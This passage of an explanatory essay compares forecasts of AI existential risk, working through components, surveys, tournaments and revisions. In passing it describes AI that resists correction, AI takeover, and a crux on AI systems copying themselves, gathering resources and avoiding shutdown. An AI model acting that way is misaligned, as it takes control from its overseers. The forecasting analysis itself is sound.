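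The 6% and the 1% therefore don't contradict each other. A cleaner test would be to split a panel at random, ask one half the six questions, and ask the other half for a single estimate of the same event by the same date.

### Why Carlsmith barely moved

Carlsmith said he had updated somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not heavily. The arguments in their reviews hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to defer to their estimates alone on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

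The last reason is legitimate, because news that a forecaster fully expects shouldn't change their estimate, but it is easy to claim afterwards. Carlsmith acknowledged that he hadn't written down a prediction of the superforecasters' answers, although he thought he would have expected them to be lower than his own. He still couldn't ignore the result altogether. He reasoned, in line with Yudkowsky's conservation of expected evidence, that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried.

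His doubts about deferring to the superforecasters are strongest for the sixth premise, because whether a permanent AI takeover would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, and a good record of predicting elections is little help in answering it. But replacing their 40% with his own 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the fourth and fifth premises, which are factual questions about how much damage AI systems will do and whether people can stop them.

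He also conceded that forecasters' skill may lie in how they weigh considerations everyone already knows. If so, their written arguments would look unimpressive even when their estimates were good, which weakens his first reason for not changing his own estimate. He didn't say how much he had changed it or give new component estimates, so outsiders can't judge whether "somewhat" was enough.

### Components fitted to known totals

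Most people with a well-known p(doom) have never published components, but anyone can invent a set that produces the right total. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this openly to illustrate their model. It has four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events in its path:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans
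- p₂: it takes over the important decisions
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but it later goes wrong and resists correction

There are two routes to doom, and they exclude one another, so the model adds them:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route has a probability of 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. The second route, which would be easy to leave out of a simple chain, accounts for a third of that total. Growiec and Prettner point out that the model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

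They chose sets of components to match the published totals of well-known people, and warn readers not to attribute the components to those people. The table shows four of their scenarios. The last column, calculated from their numbers, is the chance that AI takes over and everything goes well.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Good takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
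| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2% |

The first three totals are close together, but they come from very different scenarios. In the first, there is an even chance that transformative AI does not arrive in the period. In the second, it certainly arrives, but humans will probably stay in charge. In the third, AI will probably take over and be good for people. Growiec and Prettner stress that these differences matter for economic growth and welfare even when p(doom) is the same. They would also matter for policy, since work on keeping humans in control addresses the main uncertainty in the second scenario but would mostly prevent good outcomes in the third.

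The fourth scenario shows how badly a fit can misrepresent the reasoning behind a total. Growiec and Prettner fit it to superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and give transformative AI only a 20% chance of arriving. Good Judgment's superforecasters, a different panel, gave AGI a 60% chance of existing by 2100. Transformative AI is a somewhat higher bar than AGI, but the fitted scenario still implies that little will change, whereas Good Judgment's panel expected major advances and doubted they would end in disaster. Setting p₁ to 60% and p₂ to about 3.3% would produce the same 0.38%.

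Infinitely many combinations of the four unknown components can produce the same total. A total of 20% requires only that p₁ and p₂ each be at least 20%, but very high totals are more restrictive. In this model, anyone who puts p(doom) at 95% must be at least 95% sure that transformative AI will arrive, and at least 95% sure that it will take over if it does. Fitting the model to such high totals can reveal commitments that people may not have stated.

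Fitting can also help an interviewer question a forecaster whose total hasn't changed. Suppose the forecaster started with the first scenario and transformative AI then arrived, raising p₁ from 50% to 100%. If nothing else changed, the total would double to 37.5%. To stay at 19%, the forecaster could halve the chance of a takeover to 25%, or leave it at 50% and cut both p₃ and p₄ to about 21%. They would need evidence that people can keep control of important decisions to justify the first change, or evidence that AI systems have good goals and accept correction to justify the second. If the interviewer works out these options beforehand, they can ask which one the forecaster believes and what the forecaster has learned that supports it.

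## Superforecasters and experts in tournaments

Asking forecasters what they have learned works only if they will explain their totals in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people who disagree about AI explain their estimates to each other, first in a large tournament and then in a smaller project that spent far more time on AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other threats to humanity. Over four stages they made their own forecasts, revised them in teams, and wrote up the main arguments on each side. The institute gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. The table shows the tournament's median estimates for AI, as quoted in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

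| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The extinction question also counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The experts and superforecasters disagree mostly about whether AI will kill people on a huge scale. The experts' probability of such a catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's probability of extinction by its probability of catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would leave almost nobody alive. That chance is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, a difference of only a factor of 1.4.

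### Scoring forecasts nobody can check

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for questions about the years after 2030. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest got the best scores. Someone who personally put AI extinction at 10% could therefore score well by predicting that the superforecasters would say 0.4% and the experts 3%.

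The method assumes that the judgment of a group of careful people is the best available substitute for the truth, and it rewards participants for understanding how others reason. But it can't detect a mistake everyone shares. If the panel stays at a familiar number out of habit, the people who predict that number get the top scores.

Participants with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This would support the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting distant events, which nobody has yet been able to test. Superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may have already known each other's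 views.

Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will prove them wrong for decades. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

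Another possible explanation is that participants spread their attention over too many questions. The tournament had 59, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15. One superforecaster recalled that discussion stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, and would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as when AI would become dangerous.

### Estimates that assume AGI

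In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction on the assumption that AGI exists by 2070.

| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

(The first row is lower than the tournament's medians because it covers only the people who answered the survey.)

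By the law of total probability, someone who held the superforecasters' figures could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%, because 22.5% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.225%. For someone with the experts' figures, the limit is 33%. Good Judgment's superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 40%, which would exceed the first limit, since 40% × 1% is 0.4%.

That comparison doesn't show that any forecaster was incoherent. Good Judgment's panel was a different group answering a differently worded question, and a group's median answers can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are coherent. The survey's conditional questions also asked about extinction from any cause, while the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, so some of the 1% could be the risk of something unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war. A proper check would need each person's probability of AGI by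 2070 and their estimates for the same event with and without AGI.

### Did the briefing anchor the experts?

The tournament's reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One critic of the results suggested that the experts had been subconsciously afraid to stray far from 5%, and that superforecasters are better at resisting such influence. After all, the public's answers had changed enormously with the format of the question and the examples beside it.

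But both groups had the same list, and the superforecasters' final estimate was below 0.5%. If the list was responsible for the experts' 3%, it must have affected them much more than it affected the superforecasters. That is possible, but the anchoring experiments give little reason to expect it, since neither enjoying thinking nor being warned about anchoring protected people from it.

Selection is a simpler explanation for the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The critic noted that most of the listed estimates came from the same movement. Many of the experts may therefore have agreed with those estimates before reading them.

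Participants' accounts suggest a different kind of influence. One participant, who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, thought others had been unwilling to go above the published estimates, which reached about 10%, because they saw that as the most alarming opinion a sensible person could hold. If so, the published estimates would have held down the highest answers without raising the low ones, and the experts' true median might have been higher than 3%. Another participant recalled that about an eighth of their team had copied the structure of Carlsmith's forecast and filled in their own numbers, which doesn't require anchoring on his total.

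Some participants also complained that others made little effort. One said that only about a third of their team joined in the discussion. Another said that some people gave an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, and that one person predicted fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Anyone that careless might well have copied a number from the briefing. But a few absurd answers barely affect a median, and these accounts are recollections from a few people who chose to comment.

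The critic's claim remains possible but unproven. To test it, the institute would have had to collect forecasts before participants saw the list, or show the list to a random half of them.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The institute's next project gave participants much more time. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended most of the concerned participants.

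Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks they had a call with an opponent in which each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments well, so low effort and misunderstanding are unlikely to explain much of the remaining disagreement.

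The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined narrowly as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over a large surviving population wouldn't count. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The concerned group had 11 members, so its median was the sixth-highest estimate. The same participant held sixth place at the beginning and the end, so the five-point drop in the median reflects only that person's revision. Five of the others didn't change their estimates, and another went from 60% to 30% without affecting the median. Among the sceptics, the median rose slightly while the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

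The participants' reasons are more informative than the medians. The table gives some of them.

| Group | Before | After | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | AI might take over without everyone dying |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Public and political attention to AI risk had grown |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | Important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
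| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | Humans' effect on other human species gave a less bleak precedent than expected |
| Sceptic | 1.5% | 1% | To match the participant's calculations on another question |
| Sceptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | The transition from human to AI control could be dangerous |
| Sceptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | The participant's answers to Carlsmith's questions implied a far lower risk |

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the reaction of politicians or the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from the news and might have happened without the project.

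The sceptic in the last row answered Carlsmith's questions, and the product of the answers was roughly 0.002%, about a hundredth of their direct estimate. They explained that they had been "hedging up" because 2100 is so far away and because they disliked answering 0%. They then halved the direct estimate. On the log-odds scale that Lindley and colleagues suggest, the revised figure gives the original estimate about 85% of the weight. The explanation doesn't support that particular weight, but general distrust of long-range calculations is a reason to give the product less than full weight.

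Another sceptic revised an estimate twice for opposing reasons, as one would expect from a forecaster who isn't defending a number. This person started at 3% and raised one component after discussing *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. They later lowered the total because they expected regulation to slow down AI research, and they finished at 2%.

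A third sceptic, who started at 0.000001%, noticed that this estimate conflicted with the conservation of expected evidence, which implies that someone who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They therefore raised the estimate tenfold and eventually reached 0.0001%, admitting that the last revision had "very little in the way of logic".

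### Agreement on one step

The two groups agreed about one important component, the arrival of *powerful AI*, which the researchers defined as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median probability that it would arrive by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

Dividing the final totals by these figures gives the risk if powerful AI arrives, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. These conditional risks differ by a factor of about 170, as the totals did. The two groups therefore disagree almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and a breakthrough that made its arrival certain would barely change the gap between them.

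The sceptics thought that physical tasks and a few difficult mental ones would still require humans for a long time, that AI would have little reason to kill everyone, and that doing so would be hard. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant.

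Over a longer period the totals were much closer. The researchers asked about six bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |
| Sum of the medians | 99% | 109.6% |

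In the fourth row, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within 1,000 years and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger this century, while the sceptics expected most of it later. Two people with these views could agree on the thousand-year total but disagree about almost every policy for the next decade.

One person's answers should add up to about 100%, or slightly more if they think such disasters could strike in more than one period. The sceptics' medians exceed 100% by almost 10 points. The survey also asked for the chance of each of the six outcomes by 2100, which were worded to be mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added without double counting. The sceptics' medians add up to 7.56%, almost exactly the 7.6% they gave for the whole set. The concerned group's add up to 23.5%, well below their 35% for the whole set.

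Neither result is much evidence of whether individuals' estimates were consistent. Suppose three people each assign 20% to a different hazard and 1% to each of the other two. Each person's total is 22%, but the median for every hazard is 1%, and the medians add up to 3%. The concerned group's 11.5-point shortfall could have arisen the same way if its members agreed that AI was dangerous but disagreed about how. The sceptics' near-perfect match could equally be luck.

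### What a crux is worth

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts for the most promising, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030. For each crux, participants estimated its probability and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used those answers and each participant's total risk estimate to calculate the risk if it didn't happen.

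Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a useful crux for someone whose total is 25%. There is a 20% chance that it happens, in which case the total falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, the total rises to 29.7%. By the law of total probability, the two possible estimates average out to today's:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The crux's *value of information* measures how far the two possible estimates lie from the present one, weighted by how likely each is. If p is the present estimate and q a possible later one, the researchers measure the distance between them as

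D(q) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

With q₁ as the estimate if the crux happens and q₂ as the estimate if it doesn't, the value of information is

P(crux) × D(q₁) + P(no crux) × D(q₂)

The logarithms give weight to changes in small probabilities, such as a doubling of risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. A question has the maximum value if its answer would settle whether the catastrophe happens. The crux in the example is worth about 5% of that maximum. The best available crux was worth about 5% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and almost 10% to the median sceptic.

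Many popular topics had no value of information. In the project's data files (the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*), a sceptic with the alias Eve gives a 15% chance to a wave of serious cyberattacks that rely on AI. Eve's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 3% whether or not the attacks happen, so the value of information is zero. Faster economic growth in the United States by 2030 also had zero value of information for the median participant in each group.

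A crux can be informative to each side without reducing their disagreement. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows its effect on a typical pair of opponents, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

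| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combine into about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, which is roughly one point, or 5%, smaller than before.

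By Yael's own numbers, resolving the crux wouldn't narrow the gap on average. Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by Yael's 31.5% probability of the discovery, must average to the current 22.9%, and Blake's estimate would hardly change either way. The expected convergence comes entirely from giving the discovery a lower probability than Yael does. Even at Blake's 15%, Yael's estimate would fall only to 21.1% on average.

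A crux is good for closing a gap between two people's forecasts when they disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the growth has happened, they will almost entirely agree about the risk. The real groups were in nearly the opposite position, agreeing that powerful AI was coming but disagreeing about what would follow.

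Participants also disagreed about what explosive economic growth would mean for the risk. Ten said that world growth of more than 15% in a year by 2070 would raise their estimates, eight said it would lower them and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control AI. If the growth happens, most participants would change their estimates, but the panel's median could stay the same.

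### When conditional answers don't fit

Some sets of answers were impossible. If someone gives a crux a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if the crux happens, their total must be at least 5%. A total of 1% would require a negative probability of catastrophe if the crux didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to revise such answers, and dropped the set if the participant refused or the new answers were still impossible. They dropped six of the 647 sets for this reason, and seven more that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the crux didn't happen, which they took to be mistakes.

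The 2% failure rate is limited evidence of consistency, because the test was easy to pass, especially for people with high totals. Someone with a total of 25% who gives a crux a 20% chance can name any risk up to 100% if the crux happens and still pass. A sceptic with a total of 0.1% who gives the crux the same chance fails by naming anything above 0.5%. The researchers could have made the test harder by also asking directly for the risk if the crux does not happen.

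Coherent answers can also be unreliable. The researchers asked twice about a pair of disasters in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people by 2030. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their starting estimate.

People may also misjudge how they will react to news. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their totals within weeks because of the political response to AI. A forecaster's stated cruxes are therefore weak evidence of what will change the total.

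The project also asked about each crux separately, so it can't show how participants would react to several at once. Suppose either of two discoveries alone would raise a forecaster's estimate from 10% to 15%. Both together would raise it to about 22% if they are independent evidence, but only to about 15% if they are signs of the same underlying progress, because the second would then add little.

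A related project, Conditional Trees, addresses this problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. A later question in the tree can depend on the answer to an earlier one, so the forecaster in the example would estimate the effect of the second discovery given that the first had happened. This makes the cruxes more like the steps of a chain, and it is harder to count the same news twice.

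### After the first results

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, counting each deadline as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on these questions. But both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

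| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

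By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. They predicted too low a price for green hydrogen and too much capture of carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off on both. So the results don't show that experts are better forecasters in general, or that everyone underestimates new technology.

Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whether the 0.38% or the 3% estimate deserves more trust. The results also include only four on AI, and many of the other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

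The follow-up scored the forecasts made in 2022 and doesn't report any new estimates for 2100, so it can't show whether the participants have changed their totals since then.

Forecasters should still reconsider their estimates despite the lack of correlation, which bears on whose judgment to trust, because the benchmark results are evidence about AI itself. What those results imply depends on why a forecaster's total was low. The 2023 sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Becoming certain of it would raise their totals by at most a ninth, unless they also expected it sooner, which would leave more time for something to go wrong before 2100. Several of them argued that 2100 was too early for AI to become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and they have more reason to revise.

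The same applies to any tournament participant whose estimate depended on slow progress. Suppose that in 2022 a superforecaster put the total risk of extinction from AI at 0.225%, the chance of AGI by 2070 at 15%, and the risk if AGI arrived by then at 1%. The risk if it did not arrive by then must have been about 0.09%. If the superforecaster raised the chance of AGI by 2070 to 50% after seeing the results of the next three years, the total should have risen to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.09%, or about 0.54%.

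To stay at 0.225%, the superforecaster would have to cut their estimate of the risk, given that AGI arrives, from 1% to about 0.36%. Better safety research or stronger regulation, unlike high scores on mathematics tests, might justify that cut. The concerned participants of 2023 gave such reasons when they lowered their own estimates.

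## Estimates repeated over time

Testing whether an overall estimate stays the same while its components change requires asking the same questions more than once, preferably of the same people. Few projects have done this for AI risk.

### Three surveys with the same median

The best-known steady estimate comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, who devised the waterfall example. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked how likely the long-run effect of such machines on humanity was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

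| Survey | Respondents | Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, and the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer while the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. The date isn't a component of that estimate, because respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and the question included no deadline for the harm. Someone could therefore expect the technology much sooner and still answer 5% without contradiction.

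An estimate of the risk by a fixed date would have had to change. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if human-level AI arrives, and raises their estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2100 from 65% to 80%. If any catastrophe would follow soon after, the risk by 2100 rises from about 3.3% to 4%. Earlier arrival could also raise the 5% by leaving less time to prepare, but the researcher would have to judge that separately.

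The surveys contain evidence that some things that should affect the answers don't. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others gave the probability that humans' *inability to control* advanced AI would cause such an outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet in both 2022 and 2023 its median was 10%, while the median for the broader event was 5%. Mentioning a specific cause apparently doubled the median answer, as the research on unpacking would predict. Neither median changed after a year of fast AI progress.

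A median can also stay at a round number because many respondents choose it. If 45% of respondents answer below 5%, 15% answer exactly 5% and 40% answer above it, almost a tenth of all respondents could move from below 5% to above it without changing the median. At least 2,040 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey hadn't taken part in 2022, so the comparison is mostly between different people. The three medians of 5% therefore don't show that anyone made offsetting revisions or kept the same estimate.

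### Ord's one in six

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause over the next hundred years at one in six (16.7%), and he also estimated the component risks. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he reexamined four of the biggest risks. The last column of the table shows what the total would be if each risk doubled, assuming that the risks are independent.

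| Risk | Estimate in the book | Direction by 2024 | Total if this risk doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down | 16.8% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up | 16.8% |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed | 19.5% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed | 25.9% |

Ord gave no new numbers and didn't restate the total. He explained that he had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed by that much.

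The climate and nuclear changes go in opposite directions, but they barely affect the total. Even if climate risk had vanished and nuclear risk had tripled, the total would still round to 17%. AI risk affects the total far more, and rounding leaves the most uncertainty in its estimate. If "to the nearest factor of ten" is taken literally, "1 in 10" covers everything from about 3% to about 32%. With the other risks unchanged, that range would put the total anywhere from 10% to 37%.

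Ord described some changes in AI that raised the risk and others that lowered it. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that knew nothing about human values. By 2024 they were language models, which aren't inherently agents and have read an enormous amount about how people judge one another's actions. But these models need so much computing power that cautious laboratories had come to depend on large companies that wanted products quickly. In Ord's account, racing between those companies raised the risk and government interest lowered it.

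These reasons don't refer to the total, so they make a respectable case that the revisions offset each other. But Ord doesn't give the size of each revision, so readers can't tell whether the good news was as large as the bad or whether he would have called any combination of the two "mixed". His assessment also dates from February 2024. People have since built powerful agents out of language models, as he expected, so one of his reasons for reassurance is now weaker.

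His estimate for climate change also stayed the same while its components changed, but for a different reason. He splits the danger into how much carbon people emit, how much warming the carbon causes and how much damage the warming does. Emissions were no longer on the worst path that scientists had considered, and the UN's climate panel had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes reduce the chance of extreme warming rather than offsetting each other, and the published figure stays at 1 in 1,000 only because it is so coarse.

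Ord adds that emissions fell below earlier projections because people acted, whereas the narrower range for warming reflects what was learned about how dangerous the climate had been all along. Forecasters of AI risk could usefully make the same distinction. When a forecaster lowers an estimate because of new safety methods, last year's higher figure may have been right at the time. It was too high if the forecaster instead learned that existing systems were always easier to control than they seemed.

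### A panel with the same members

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better suited to tracking changes of mind because it surveys the same people repeatedly. The 2% and 62% forecasts near the start came from this panel.

In the summer of 2025, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. The panel answered again in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two rounds for the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both.

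| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |

Individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, so roughly a quarter of the panel changed their minds substantially, and much of that change cancelled out. Offsetting revisions like these can keep a panel's average steady even if every member's view has changed.

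A higher expected impact doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Someone who raises their estimate of AI's impact from the level of electricity towards that of agriculture might expect more cures as well as more danger.

The institute asked about catastrophe a few weeks later, in May and June 2026, but reported no earlier answers from the panel. The closest comparison is the 2022 tournament, which defined a global catastrophe in almost the same way.

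| Median expert, catastrophe caused by AI | Tournament, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12% | 5% |

The estimated risk by 2100 is less than half as high in LEAP as in the tournament, but the two surveyed different groups, which could account for the whole drop. The tournament's figures come from about 30 AI experts, and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. LEAP draws on AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Such a large drop within one group would be very surprising, because AI had beaten the tournament experts' expectations on every benchmark with a result.

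The tournament experts and LEAP's experts gave nearly identical forecasts for 2030, but the tournament forecast covered a little over eight years and LEAP's covered about four and a half. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, LEAP's forecast implies an annual risk more than 50% higher.

### The weight on rapid progress

LEAP's panellists also gave the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. If these were the only possible scenarios, the law of total probability would reveal how likely the experts thought rapid progress was:

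weight on rapid progress = (overall risk − risk if slow) / (risk if rapid − risk if slow)

| Catastrophe by | If slow | If rapid | Overall | Implied weight on rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 37.5% |

The three weights should be equal, because they all describe how fast AI progresses by 2030. A weight of 25% would put the overall risk by 2100 at 4%, one percentage point below the experts' answer.

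A difference of one percentage point is small, and it doesn't have to mean that the experts were inconsistent. The figures are medians, which may not match even if each expert's estimates are consistent, and people may prefer 5% to 4% because it is a rounder number. The institute also presents the overall figures as the experts' own answers, so they weren't calculated to match the scenarios.

A missing scenario may be the better explanation. When the panel began in 2025, its questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. With those weights, the overall figures fit if the risk under moderate progress is about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. Each of these lies between the risks for slow and rapid progress, so one person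 could hold all the estimates without contradiction. Moderate progress would be almost as safe as slow progress until 2050 and noticeably more dangerous later, as one might expect if moderate progress mainly delays the danger.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. The 23% is therefore a forecast of the panel's choices, not a probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% while thinking that rapid progress has almost no chance. So the closeness of the 23% to the implied weights for 2030 and 2050 is weak evidence that the experts' forecasts are coherent. The LEAP team corrected its wording after the criticism.

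The institute could check this properly by calculating each respondent's implied weight, which would show how many experts' answers require a negative weight or one above 100%. It has already done a similar calculation for another question, dividing each respondent's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, and then taking the median. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

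Another survey could also detect revisions that offset each other if it asked for the scenario weights directly. In the example near the start, raising the weight on rapid progress from 25% to 50% increases the total for 2050 from 2% to 3%. To keep the total at 2%, an expert would have to cut their estimate of the risk under rapid progress from 5% to 3%.

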